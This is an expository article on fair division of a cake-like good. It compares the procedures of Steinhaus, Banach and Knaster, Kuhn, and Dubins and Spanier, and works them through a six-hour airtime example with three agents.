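# Proportional and envy-free cake-cutting: the procedures of Steinhaus, Dubins and Spanier, and Selfridge and Conway compared

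## What does it mean to divide a cake fairly?

Cake-cutting is the problem of dividing one divisible good among several people who value its parts differently. The cake represents land and time in Procaccia's *Cake Cutting Algorithms* (2016), and Chèze's *Between Proportionnality and Envy-Freeness* (2025) adds computer memory. Such goods can be cut anywhere, and equal amounts of them can differ in value. An hour of broadcast time at eight in the evening is worth more to most stations than an hour at four in the morning, though perhaps not to a station for night workers. Dividing the good fairly is difficult because people disagree about what each part is worth, so no single price list will do, and because nobody can observe their valuations from outside.

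The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus posed the general problem while in hiding during the Second World War. A solution is a procedure, a set of rules about who cuts, who chooses and in what order, that guarantees something to everyone who follows it. The guarantee depends on what "fair" means. A person may ask for her due portion of the whole, or she may ask that nobody else get a share she would prefer to her own, which is much harder to achieve.

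### The model

In the standard model, the cake is an interval of the number line. A piece is any finite collection of intervals from the cake, so it may have several separate parts. Each of the $n$ participants, called agents, has a valuation, a function that assigns every piece a number, its worth to her. Woeginger and Sgall list the usual conditions on valuations in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*. No piece has negative worth. Valuations are additive, so two non-overlapping pieces are together worth the sum of their individual worths. They are also divisible, so an agent can cut from any piece a part worth any fraction of that piece's worth to her.

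Divisibility means that no single point of the cake has value on its own, and mathematicians call such a valuation atomless, or nonatomic. A cherry on the cake is allowed because it has some width. Stromquist (2008) remarks in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols* that it therefore makes no difference who owns the exact point where the knife falls. More importantly, as a knife slides from left to right, the value of the part behind it grows continuously through every amount between zero and the total. At some point the agent values the two sides equally, and most of the classic procedures rely on that fact or a variant of it.

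Additivity is the more doubtful assumption. To a television station that needs an unbroken hour for a film, the hour is worth more than the sum of its two halves taken separately, and a strip of land one metre wide is of little use to a builder, however long it is. The classic procedures still rely on this simplification.

Take a cake that runs from 0 to 6 and three agents, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each agent's value spreads evenly within each unit slice, and the slices are worth the following amounts to them:

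| | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The cake could be six hours of airtime. Ann only wants as much time on air as possible, Bob especially values the third hour and Carol the fourth, and all three agree on the value of the last two hours. Value is spread evenly within each hour, so half of an hour is worth half as much as the whole. The stretch from 0 to 2.5 is therefore worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to Bob.

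Most authors set every agent's total at 1. The total of 18 avoids fractions and is harmless. Aziz (2026) points out in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that multiplying all of one agent's values by a positive constant leaves all her comparisons unchanged. For the same reason, the common total does not imply that the three would enjoy the whole cake equally. Bob's 6 is a third of what the cake is worth to him, and the model provides no way to compare it with Ann's 6.

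### Two criteria and how they are related

Write $C$ for the cake, $A_i$ for the share of agent $i$, and $v_i$ for her valuation. A division is proportional if

$$v_i(A_i) \ge \frac{v_i(C)}{n} \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

so that each agent thinks she has at least one $n$-th of the whole. Among Ann, Bob and Carol that means a share worth 6 or more to its owner. A division is envy-free if

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all agents } i \text{ and } j,$$

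so that nobody would gain by swapping shares with anybody else. Hoefer and Varricchio, in *The Cake-Cutting Problem*, call the first kind of criterion threshold-based and the second comparison-based. An agent can check proportionality without knowing who got the rest of the cake. To check for envy she has to look at every other share, though still through her own eyes.

Equitability, unlike proportionality and envy-freeness, compares values between people. It requires every share to be worth the same amount to its owner. It neither implies the other two criteria nor follows from them. Suppose one agent values only the left half of a cake, another values only the right half, and each receives the half she does not value. The division is equitable because each share is worth zero to its owner, but it hardly seems fair.

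Envy-freeness implies proportionality, provided that the agents divide the whole cake. The proof takes one line. If agent $i$ envies nobody, then $v_i(A_i)$ is at least as large as each of the $n$ numbers $v_i(A_1), \dots, v_i(A_n)$, her own included, and adding up these $n$ inequalities gives

$$n \cdot v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_1) + \dots + v_i(A_n) = v_i(C).$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the claim. The last equality uses additivity and the assumption that the shares together make up the cake.

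Mehra and Psomas (2025) observe in *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* that if the whole cake did not have to be divided, envy-freeness would be the easiest criterion to satisfy, since giving everyone nothing would satisfy it. A less trivial example divides the last two hours of the airtime, on which all three agents agree, into three equal parts and leaves the first four hours undivided. Each agent then holds a share worth 2, envies nobody, and is far short of 6. It is therefore easy to divide part of the cake without envy, but hard to give out the rest without creating any.

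For two agents, the converse also holds. If Ann values her share at half the cake or more, then by additivity she values the rest, which is the other agent's share, at half or less. So with two agents, a division of the whole cake is proportional if and only if it is envy-free.

With three agents the argument breaks down. An agent who holds a third of the cake by her own estimate knows that the other two shares are together worth two thirds to her, but not how that amount splits between them. Suppose someone cuts the six hours into three blocks of equal length:

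| | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bob | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Carol | 2 | 10 | 6 |

If Ann gets the first block, Bob the middle one and Carol the last, the shares are worth 6, 9 and 6 to their owners, so the division is proportional. But Carol values Bob's block at 10 and would rather have it. If she and Bob swap, Bob has a block he values at 6 and prefers Carol's, which he values at 9. Giving Ann the middle block doesn't help either, because Bob or Carol would then have to take the first block, which each of them values at less than 6.

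A division can give every agent more than proportionality requires and still be far from envy-free. Chèze, who distinguishes degrees of fairness between these two criteria, gives an example with four agents. Three of them value their own shares at a third of the cake, more than the required quarter, but each of the three values the fourth agent's share at two thirds.

Some divisions of the six hours are envy-free. In one, Ann gets the first and last hours, Bob the second and third, and Carol the fourth and fifth. Ann values each of the three shares at 6. Bob values his own share at 8, Ann's at 4 and Carol's at 6. Carol values her own at 9 and the other two at 4 and 5. Anyone who can see the whole table of values can find this division with a little trial and error. But no one sees the table before a procedure begins, and the agents may have reasons not to reveal their rows.

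### Cut-and-choose

In an old solution for two people, one agent cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally. The other takes whichever piece he prefers, and the cutter keeps the one left.

Woeginger and Sgall introduce cake-cutting with a poem by Lewis Carroll in which an owl and a panther share a pie. The panther eats the crust, the gravy and the meat, and the owl gets the dish. If the owl had cut the pie into two pieces that it valued equally and let the panther choose, the owl would have been sure of half by its own measure. The panther would also have got at least half by its own measure, because two pieces that make up the whole cannot both be worth less than half. Each would therefore have got a proportional share, which also rules out envy when there are only two agents.

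If Ann and Carol use the method on the six hours with Ann as the cutter, Ann cuts at 3, making each side worth 9 to her. Carol values the left side at 6 and the right side at 12, so she takes the right. If Carol is the cutter, she cuts at 3.5, where her running total reaches 1 + 1 + 4 + 3 = 9. Ann then chooses the left piece, worth 10.5 to her, over the right, worth 7.5. In both cases the truthful cutter gets exactly half and the chooser gets more, so the roles are not equally good, even if chance decides who gets which.

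Each truthful agent is guaranteed at least half by her own measure, however the other behaves. If Carol chose out of spite and took the left side of Ann's cut, worth only 6 to her, Ann would still have her 9. If Ann cut foolishly at 1, Carol would take the five hours on the right, worth 17 to her, and Ann would be left with 3. An agent who departs from the rules therefore risks getting less than half. In *Envy-free Cake Division*, Su accordingly states the guarantee in terms of strategy, as a share that each player can secure by playing well.

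Woeginger and Sgall build this into their definition of a fair procedure for any number $n$ of agents. Every agent must have a strategy that secures her one $n$-th of the cake, even if all the others conspire against her. It is enough to prove this guarantee for the case where all agents are honest. If a liar's answers are consistent with some valuation, the procedure runs exactly as it would with an honest agent who had that valuation. Since the procedure works for all valuations, the truthful agents still receive their guaranteed shares. If the liar's answers contradict each other, whoever runs the procedure can replace them with arbitrary consistent ones. The guarantee leaves open whether an agent could get more than her guaranteed share by lying.

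### Cuts and connected pieces

Two procedures may offer the same guarantee but differ greatly in how much they require. The oldest measure of this is the number of cuts. Dividing a cake among $n$ agents takes at least $n-1$ cuts, and a division with exactly $n-1$ gives every agent a connected piece, meaning a single interval. The envy-free division of the six hours above needs three cuts, one more than the minimum, because Ann's share lies at both ends of the evening. This may be tolerable for airtime, but a scattered share of land can be worth much less than the sum of its parts. That is one reason to ask for connected pieces, although the model attaches no value to them.

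A procedure may ask agents to mark places where nobody ends up cutting, so the number of cuts depends on whether those marks count. Stromquist uses the word "cut" only for a mark that becomes the end of someone's piece, so the number of cuts describes the resulting division. Woeginger and Sgall count every mark as a cut, which measures the work that goes into the division.

### Counting questions

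A finer measure is the number of questions the agents have to answer. Jack Robertson and William Webb proposed the now-standard framework, which allows only two kinds of question, called queries. In an evaluation query, an agent says what a given interval is worth to her. In a cut query, an agent receives a starting point and a value, and says where an interval from that point must end to be worth that much to her.

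Cut-and-choose takes two such queries. In the first, a cut query, Ann reports that the piece starting at 0 reaches a value of 9 for her at point 3. In the second, an evaluation query, Carol reports that the interval from 0 to 3 is worth 6 to her. That is less than half of 18, so Carol gets the right piece and Ann keeps the left. If Carol had answered 9 or more, she would have received the left piece. Two queries are enough because the totals are common knowledge and, by additivity, the right piece is worth the total minus the value of the left.

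Without the restriction to two forms of question, the count would mean very little. Woeginger and Sgall describe a procedure that would then divide any cake proportionally with only $2n-1$ cuts. Each agent first makes one mark, and the decimal expansion of its position encodes all the points that split the cake into $n$ parts of equal value to her. A referee can work out a proportional division from these $n$ marks alone, and the agents then make the $n-1$ cuts it requires. Because a single real number can carry unlimited information, the agents disclose everything relevant despite the small number of cuts. Stromquist considers a variant in which agents encode their whole valuations, and rejects it as foreign to the spirit of the subject. Robertson–Webb queries close this loophole because an honest agent can answer each one only with the number requested.

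Some authors let a query begin anywhere on the cake, and others only at its left end or at points that came up in earlier answers. For additive valuations, this choice usually changes the number of queries by at most a constant factor. For example, to find where a piece starting at 1 must end to be worth 8 to Bob, one can ask him what the interval from 0 to 1 is worth (1) and then where a piece starting at 0 must end to be worth 9. He answers 3, and the second and third slices are worth 2 + 6 = 8 to him. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected $\varepsilon$-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) sets out these conventions and notes that only queries are counted, no matter how much arithmetic is done between them. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents*, add that a limit on the number of queries also limits the number of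 cuts. The reverse does not hold if evaluations are not counted, as was the case in much of the earlier literature.

### Discrete, finite and bounded procedures

A discrete procedure consists of separate questions of this sort. In a moving-knife procedure, by contrast, someone slides a knife slowly over the cake while the agents watch, and an agent calls out when the knife reaches a point that matters to her. Until then she is in effect answering "not yet" at each of the infinitely many points the knife passes. In some cases one can replace the knife by asking each agent in advance where she would call. In *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Nisan (2017) formally define moving-knife procedures and report that only the one by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier translates exactly into Robertson–Webb queries. Other procedures have agents follow two or more knives at once, and Stromquist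 sees no obvious way to turn these into a finite series of bids or trims.

Discrete procedures differ in whether the maximum number of queries is known in advance. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) calls a protocol finite if it ends for every collection of valuations, even if the number of queries depends on those valuations. It calls a protocol bounded if the number of queries has a limit that depends only on the number of agents. Cut-and-choose is bounded because it never takes more than two queries.

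A procedure can be finite without being bounded, as a loop shows. Suppose that Ann values her share more than Bob's, and call the difference her lead. Some cake is still undivided. Each round gives out part of this remainder and halves its value to Ann, and the rounds continue until she values it less than her lead. If the remainder starts at 9, this takes four rounds when her lead is 1 and fourteen when it is 0.001. The loop ends for every positive lead, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of them, because the lead can be arbitrarily small. Such loops are an obstacle in envy-free division. According to Aziz, it took more than twenty years to get from the first finite protocol for any number of agents, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published in 1995, to a bounded one.

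## How did Steinhaus, Banach and Knaster guarantee everyone a fair share?

Mathematicians have known since the 1940s how to divide a cake proportionally among any number of people without an open-ended loop. The first two methods for more than two people come from occupied Poland.

### A problem from the war years

Hugo Steinhaus, a professor in Lwów, went into hiding with his wife in July 1941, after German troops took the city. They left Lwów that November and stayed in hiding until the end of the war. MacTutor's *Hugo Dyonizy Steinhaus*, a biography in an online archive of the history of mathematics, dates the cake problem to 1944. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* places his work on it in Lwów, but he had left the city by then. Steinhaus found a method for three people but could not extend it to four. He put the question to Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, who solved it for any number.

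In 1946, Knaster published a three-page note on the problem in French, which *Optimal partitioning of a measurable space* cites. Steinhaus presented the problem in Washington in September 1947. He published the general solution in *The Problem of Fair Division* (1948) and credited it to Banach and Knaster.

Hill (2008), in *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting*, objected to an article that had credited the classical moving-knife procedure to Dubins and Spanier. They had recast Banach and Knaster's solution in 1961 and clearly credited it to them. Hill also calls Banach and Knaster "Steinhaus's students", which is doubtful for Knaster, who wrote his thesis under Stefan Mazurkiewicz in 1922. Banach owed more to Steinhaus, who met him in a Kraków park in 1916 after overhearing the words "Lebesgue measure" from a bench, and later described him as his greatest discovery. Knaster also devised a different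 procedure for indivisible goods, such as a car or a house. The heirs make sealed bids, the highest bidder gets the item, and the others receive money as compensation (MacTutor, *Knaster*).

### One divides, the others accept

Steinhaus's method for three people is now called the lone divider. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces, each worth exactly a third to her. Bob and Carol then each say which pieces they accept, meaning those they value at a third of the cake or more. Each must accept at least one, since three pieces each worth less than a third could not add up to the whole.

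Usually Bob and Carol can each take a different piece that they accept, and Ann keeps the remaining one, so all three get at least a third. This works whenever Bob or Carol accepts two or more pieces, because the other can choose first, and also when each accepts only one piece and the two pieces differ.

The method needs another step only if Bob and Carol each accept only one piece, and it is the same one. Ann then takes one of the two pieces they both rejected, which is worth exactly a third to her and less than a third to each of them. Bob and Carol therefore each value the remaining two pieces at more than two thirds of the cake. They put these pieces back together and play cut-and-choose, so each gets at least half of what they think the pieces are worth, which is more than a third of the cake.

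The extra cutting is unavoidable. Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*, a textbook section, explains that if both people value one piece at three quarters of the cake, handing out the pieces uncut would leave one of them with at most a quarter.

In the six-hour airtime example, Ann cuts at 2 and 4, which gives the same three two-hour blocks as before. Bob and Carol both accept the middle and right blocks, so Ann gets the left one. The division is proportional, but whichever of Bob and Carol gets the right block envies the one who gets the middle block.

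The result depends on who divides. Bob would cut at 2.5 and 4, producing blocks worth 7.5, 4.5 and 6 to Ann and 4, 8 and 6 to Carol. If Ann then took the left block, Carol the middle and Bob the right, nobody would envy anybody. But the method does not guarantee an envy-free division, because the rules would also allow Ann to end up with the right block, which she accepts, and Bob with the left, which she would prefer.

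The difficult case can arise on the same cake, because Ann may build her thirds out of separate hours. Any two hours are worth 6 to her. Suppose she groups them like this:

| | 1st and 5th hours | 2nd and 6th hours | 3rd and 4th hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Carol | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Bob and Carol both accept only the last group. Ann takes, say, the first and fifth hours, and the other four hours are worth 14 to Bob and 14 to Carol. If Carol cuts, she cuts a third of the way through the fourth hour, so that each side is worth 7 to her. Bob takes the earlier part, worth 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 to him. Everyone has at least 6, but this time Ann envies Bob, because his share is two and a third hours long and therefore worth 7 to her.

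### Kuhn's extension to larger groups

The American mathematician Harold Kuhn extended the method to any number of agents in 1967. Bożykowski (2011) notes that Kuhn found almost nobody except the Poles working on the subject, and that his article contained only their ideas. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives a compact modern version.

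The divider cuts the cake into $n$ pieces, each worth exactly $1/n$ of the whole to her, and the other agents say which pieces they accept. With many agents, several may accept only the same few pieces. The next step is therefore to find a group of agents who can each leave with a piece they accept, provided that no remaining agent accepts any of those pieces.

This condition leaves enough cake for the remaining agents. After $k$ pieces have been given out, each remaining agent values every one of them at less than $1/n$, so she values the rest of the cake at more than $(n-k)/n$. An equal share of the rest among the $n-k$ remaining agents is therefore worth more than $1/n$ to her. One of them becomes the new divider, and they repeat the procedure with the rest of the cake.

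Such a group always exists, and the divider always belongs to it. To see why, first match as many agents as possible with pieces they accept, one piece each. If everyone has a piece, the division is complete. Otherwise, proceed as follows:

1. Mark all the agents who have no piece, and mark every piece that they accept.
2. Mark the agents who hold those pieces, then every further piece that these agents accept, and continue until nothing new turns up.

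Every marked piece has a holder. If a marked piece were free, the agents along the chain that led to it could each move to the next piece, and one more agent would have a piece. That is impossible, because the matching was already as large as possible. So each marked piece belongs to a marked agent. Since some marked agents hold nothing, there are more marked agents than marked pieces.

The divider is therefore unmarked. She accepts all $n$ pieces, so if she were marked, all $n$ pieces would be marked too, which would require more than $n$ agents. The unmarked agents all hold unmarked pieces, which no marked agent accepts, so they can leave with their pieces. In the difficult case for three people, Bob and Carol are marked, and Ann leaves with her piece.

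Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi call this an envy-free matching because the agents who remain want none of the pieces given to the others. The final division need not be envy-free.

Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi put the number of queries at the order of $n^2$, since each agent answers at most $n$ of them in a round. That count seems to cover only one round. When $m$ agents remain, the divider makes $m-1$ cuts and the other $m-1$ agents each evaluate $m-1$ pieces, the value of the last piece following by subtraction. This makes $m(m-1)$ queries. If only one agent leaves in each round, the total is

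$$\sum_{m=2}^{n} m(m-1) = \frac{n^3-n}{3},$$

which is 8 for three agents and 330 for ten. The worst case is therefore of order $n^3$.

A truthful first divider gets exactly $1/n$, while the others may get more, so the agents may quarrel over who has to divide. They can draw lots to decide. Chèze found a deterministic version in which the value each agent receives does not depend on the order of the agents, though the amount of arithmetic may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi reduced this to a polynomial amount. In their version, all the agents mark their own equal divisions, and the procedure uses the division whose first mark is furthest to the left, with later marks breaking ties. Agents who accept exactly the same pieces may then have to pool what they receive and divide it again.

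On the six hours, Ann marks 2 and 4, Bob 2.5 and 4, and Carol 3 and 4. Ann's marks are used, and she gets the left block. Bob and Carol both accept the other two blocks, so they combine them and each marks the point that splits the four hours into two parts they value equally. Bob's mark, at 3.5, is to the left of Carol's, at 3⅔, so Carol accepts only the part to the right of Bob's mark, and Bob gets the part to the left. Ann values her share at 6, Bob his at 7.5 and Carol hers at 9.

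### Last diminisher

Banach and Knaster did not begin by dividing the whole cake. Their procedure settles one slice at a time:

1. The agents line up in any order, and the first cuts a slice from the cake.
2. The slice passes down the line. Each agent may trim it or let it pass, and any trimmings go back to the cake.
3. The last agent to have cut the slice must take it and leave.
4. The others repeat the procedure with the rest of the cake. When only two remain, they use cut-and-choose.

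The rules set no size for the slice. To protect herself when $m$ agents are still present, an agent cuts a slice worth $1/m$ of the remaining cake to her. If she is handed a slice worth more than that, she trims it to that value, and otherwise she leaves it unchanged. In Macmillan's version, she aims at $1/n$ of the original cake in every round, which also secures a proportional share.

The last agent to trim the slice must take it, which keeps the agents from trimming too much. Anyone who makes the slice very small, perhaps to keep others from getting a good piece, may have to take it.

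Suppose the order is Carol, Bob, Ann. Carol cuts the slice from 0 to 3, which is worth 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 to her. Bob values it at 9 and trims it to end at 2.5. Ann values the trimmed slice at 7.5 and trims it again to end at 2. She was the last to cut, so she takes the first two hours, worth 6 to her. Bob values the rest, from 2 to 6, at 15 and cuts it at 3.5 into two parts worth 7.5 each to him. Carol values the left part at 4 + 3 = 7 and the right part at 3 + 6 = 9, so she chooses the right.

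The symmetric version of lone divider produces the same division. The three values add up to 22.5, although the whole cake is worth only 18 to each person. Bob and Carol gain because they care little for the two hours that Ann took. According to the mathematician Alan Taylor, quoted in Discover, Steinhaus was the first to point out that differences in taste make fair division easier.

If Ann had gone first, she would have cut at 2 and neither of the others would have trimmed her slice. When all the agents are truthful and cut from the left, the slice goes to the one whose mark is furthest left, and their order matters only if there is a tie. At the end, however, it matters who cuts. If Carol had cut the last four hours, she would have cut at 3⅔, and she and Bob would have got 8 each.

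In the original rules, a slice may have any shape and be trimmed anywhere, so an agent may end up with scattered bits. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes a refinement that avoids this, in which agents cut slices only from the left end and trim them only on the right. Instead of cutting, each agent can mark where the slice should end, and someone then cuts at the final mark. Everyone then receives a connected piece after $n-1$ cuts, the minimum. Dubins and Spanier's moving knife is a continuous form of the same idea.

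There are $n$ turns in the first round, $n-1$ in the second, and so on down to the two turns of cut-and-choose. The total is

$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} - 1,$$

or 5 turns for three agents and 54 for ten. A referee working with Robertson–Webb queries would also have to ask the remaining agents what each departed slice was worth to them, which less than doubles the count. So the work is of order $n^2$, whereas a faster procedure by Even and Paz needs only the order of $n \log n$, as *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) notes.

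People entitled to different amounts can use the procedure too. If Ann is due half the cake and Bob and Carol a quarter each, Ann can play as two of four agents. Lindner and Rothe (2009), in *Degrees of Guaranteed Envy-Freeness in Finite Bounded Cake-Cutting Protocols*, point out that such cloning works only for rational ratios, since no whole number of clones can represent a share such as $1/\sqrt{2}$. *Cutting a cake for infinitely many guests* (2021) uses ideas from last diminisher to construct finite procedures for irrational shares, and proves that a fair division exists among infinitely many people.

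### The proof, and a conspiracy

When $m$ agents divide a cake by last diminisher, an agent who follows the strategy gets at least $1/m$ of it, whatever the others do. The proof is by induction on $m$. For two agents, the procedure is cut-and-choose, which guarantees half.

Now take $m \ge 3$ and assume the claim for $m-1$ agents. Let $L$ be the cake they are dividing, $i$ an agent who follows the strategy, and $S$ the slice that leaves in the first round. If $i$ takes $S$ herself, she was the last to cut it, and she cut it to be worth exactly $v_i(L)/m$. If somebody else takes it, then

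$$v_i(S) \le \frac{v_i(L)}{m},$$

because the slice was worth no more than that to her when it left her hands, and later trimming cannot have raised its value. What remains is therefore worth at least $\frac{m-1}{m}\,v_i(L)$ to her. By assumption she gets at least $\frac{1}{m-1}$ of the remainder, so her share satisfies

$$v_i(A_i) \ge \frac{1}{m-1}\cdot\frac{m-1}{m}\,v_i(L) = \frac{v_i(L)}{m}.$$

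For the whole cake and all $n$ agents, this is the proportional share.

The argument assumes nothing about the other agents' honesty or good sense. Steinhaus pointed out in his 1948 article that even if all the others conspire against one participant, and are willing to hurt themselves to do it, they cannot deprive him of his fair share.

Suppose Ann and Bob conspire against Carol, who got 9 when everyone was honest. Carol again cuts the slice from 0 to 3. Ann and Bob each value it at 9 and should trim it, but they let it pass, so Carol has to take it and gets 6. Ann and Bob are left with the last three hours, which each of them values at 9. An even split gives them 4.5 each, less than the third each could have secured. They also can't push Carol below 6, because if one of them trims her slice and takes it, she values the rest at 12 or more and gets at least half of that.

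Steinhaus's claim therefore holds for an agent's guaranteed share, but not for any surplus the agent might have hoped for. The conspiracy reduced Carol's surplus by 3 but left her guaranteed share intact.

The lone-divider procedure resists conspiracies in the same way. A truthful divider gets one of the pieces she cut to be equal by her own valuation. Any other truthful agent either gets a piece she accepts or stays in the division while the others take only pieces she rejects, whatever lies they tell about their preferences.

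Lindner and Rothe call a proportional procedure strategy-proof if a cheater loses her guarantee of a fair share while everyone else keeps theirs. Last diminisher meets this definition. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) shows that it does not meet the stricter definition economists usually use, under which nobody can ever gain by lying.

### Who can envy whom

When everyone follows last diminisher honestly, Ann values her own share at 6 and Carol's two and a half hours at 7.5, so she envies Carol. Bob values his own share and Carol's at 7.5 each, and Ann's at 3. Carol values her own share at 9, Bob's at 7 and Ann's at 2. Ann, who left first, is the only one who envies anyone.

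This follows a general rule: under last diminisher, truthful agents can envy only those who leave after them. Suppose $j$ leaves with slice $S$ while $m$ agents are dividing $L$, and $i$ stays. The proof above contains both of the inequalities needed:

$$v_i(S) \le \frac{v_i(L)}{m} \le v_i(A_i).$$

So $i$ does not envy $j$. The last two agents divide what remains by cut-and-choose, so neither envies the other. But an agent who has already left cannot influence how the others divide the rest, and a single share may end up with most of what she values in it.

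Lindner and Rothe turn this into a measure. Among $n$ agents there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs in which one might envy the other, and they count the pairs in which a procedure rules envy out even in the worst case. For last diminisher the number is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 2.$$

The fraction includes each later agent's lack of envy toward each earlier one. One of the two extra pairs comes from cut-and-choose, where neither agent envies the other. The second comes from the first agent to leave, because there is at least one other agent she does not envy. She has at least $1/n$ of the cake, so if she valued every other share above her own, the shares would add up to more than the whole.

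With three agents, the last diminisher procedure rules out envy in five of the six ordered pairs. The lone divider procedure rules it out in only $2n-2$ pairs, which is four when $n=3$, because Bob and Carol may each take a piece they accepted and still prefer the other's.

The formula for last diminisher applies to the version in which every slice is worth $1/n$ of the original cake. If agents instead aim for an equal part of what remains, someone who leaves with exactly $1/m$ of the remaining cake cannot envy all $m-1$ agents still dividing the rest, by the same addition as before. For four agents, this raises the number of pairs without envy from eight to nine out of twelve.

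Brams and Taylor described a way to reduce the remaining envy in their 1996 book on fair division. An agent who has won a slice stays in the line, and if she wins another, she returns the first to the cake. She tries for a new slice only if it is worth more than her current one by a small fixed amount. On a cake worth 18, with a step of 0.1, she can exchange slices at most 180 times, and no one ends up envying anyone by more than the step. However, the agents are no longer guaranteed connected pieces, because others cut up the returned slices again.

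## What did Dubins and Spanier add with a moving knife?

In last diminisher, many people can trim a slice before somebody takes it. In 1961 the American mathematicians Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier replaced the trimming with a single sweep of a knife across the cake. Their article, *How to Cut a Cake Fairly*, also proves that much fairer divisions exist, but it doesn't show how to find them.

### One sweep of the knife

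A referee holds a knife over the left end of the cake and moves it slowly to the right.

1. Each agent watches the part between the last cut (at first, the left end of the cake) and the knife. She calls out as soon as she values it at $1/n$ of the whole cake.
2. The referee cuts there, and the caller takes the slice and leaves. If several agents call at once, any one of them may have it.
3. The knife moves on from the cut, and the remaining agents keep the same target.
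4. When only one agent remains, she takes the rest of the cake.

On the six hours of airtime, the target is 6. Ann reaches it first, when the knife is at 2, and takes the first two hours. Bob values the third hour at exactly 6, so he calls at 3. Carol values that hour at only 4 and would have called at 3⅓. She keeps the last three hours. The three agents value the shares as follows:

| | Ann's share, 0–2 | Bob's share, 2–3 | Carol's share, 3–6 |
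|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Bob | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Carol | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Everyone has at least 6, and Carol has twice that. Ann and Bob both value Carol's share at 9, so they both envy her.

The division is always proportional. An agent who calls truthfully gets exactly $1/n$ of the cake. Now consider an agent $i$ who has not yet left when round $r$ begins. Others have taken $r-1$ slices, and she values each of them at $1/n$ of the cake or less, since otherwise she would have called first. The rest of the cake, $L_r$, is therefore worth at least

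$$v_i(L_r) \ge v_i(C) - (r-1)\,\frac{v_i(C)}{n} = \frac{n-r+1}{n}\,v_i(C)$$

to her. While two or more agents remain, this is at least two $n$-ths. The value behind the knife grows continuously, so the knife reaches her target before it reaches the end of the cake, and somebody calls in every round. After $n-1$ rounds, the last agent still has a remainder worth $1/n$ or more to her. Each round takes one cut, so there are $n-1$ cuts in all, the minimum, and every share is a connected piece.

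As with last diminisher, the argument relies only on agent $i$'s honesty. If she calls too early, she gets less than $1/n$. If she waits too long, another agent may take a slice that she values at more than $1/n$, and she loses her guarantee. Suppose Ann lets the knife run to 2.5, where Bob calls. She values the remaining three and a half hours at 10.5, and what she gets now depends on the third agent. If that agent called at 4.2, Ann would get a piece she values at 5.4.

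### The same procedure with marks

Hill and Morrison (2008), in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*, describe the moving knife as a continuous version of a discrete procedure. That procedure is last diminisher with slices cut from the left, since the player who would cut furthest to the left is also the first to call.

A referee can therefore replace the moving knife with questions. In each round, he asks every remaining agent where she would call, and he cuts at the leftmost mark. For the airtime, Ann answers 2, Bob 2.5 and Carol 3. Ann leaves with her slice, and the referee asks the other two again, starting from 2. Bob answers 3 and Carol 3⅓, so Bob takes the third hour. Every question is a cut query, and the procedure uses as many queries as last diminisher has turns, which is 5 for three agents. The referee doesn't need to ask what a departed slice was worth to the others,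 because the target stays at $1/n$ of the original cake.

The disadvantage of the fixed target is that each caller gets exactly her due and the last agent gets the entire surplus. *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions*, a set of teaching notes, describes a version in which the remaining agents reset their target after each cut to an equal part of what is left. Bob then waits until the knife reaches 3.5, and the division is the same as in the run of last diminisher above, where only Ann envies anyone.

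The referee learns more from marks than from calls. When Ann stops the knife at 2, Bob and Carol have disclosed only that neither values the first two hours above 6. When all three make marks, the referee also learns the other two marks, 2.5 and 3, which he can use. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010), in *Divide-and-conquer*, point out that almost all proportional procedures give at least one agent exactly $1/n$. Their procedure avoids this by cutting between marks. With three agents, the first cut falls between the two leftmost marks, and the agent with the leftmost mark gets the left piece. The other two then mark the midpoint of the rest by their own measures, and the second cut falls between those marks.

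If the referee cuts halfway between Ann's mark and Bob's, at 2.25, Ann gets a piece she values at 6.75. Bob values the rest at 13.5 and Carol values it at 15, and both put its midpoint at 3.75. A cut there gives Bob the left part, worth 6.75 to him, and Carol the right part, worth 7.5 to her. All three get more than 6. Nobody envies anybody on these valuations, but the method doesn't guarantee that, and Brams and colleagues give an example in which their method leaves some envy.

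### Exact division

The second half of the 1961 article starts from a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. Every possible piece of the cake has a list of values, one for each agent. For Ann, Bob and Carol, the first hour has the list (3, 1, 1) and the third hour has (3, 6, 4). Each list is a point in three-dimensional space, or in $n$-dimensional space if there are $n$ agents. If no single point of the cake has value on its own, the set of all these lists is convex, which means that whenever it contains two lists, it also contains every list on the straight line between them. This is Lyapunov's theorem, usually stated as the convexity of the range of a nonatomic vector measure. A "piece" here can be any set that the agents can measure, however scattered, which is a wider meaning than in the standard model.

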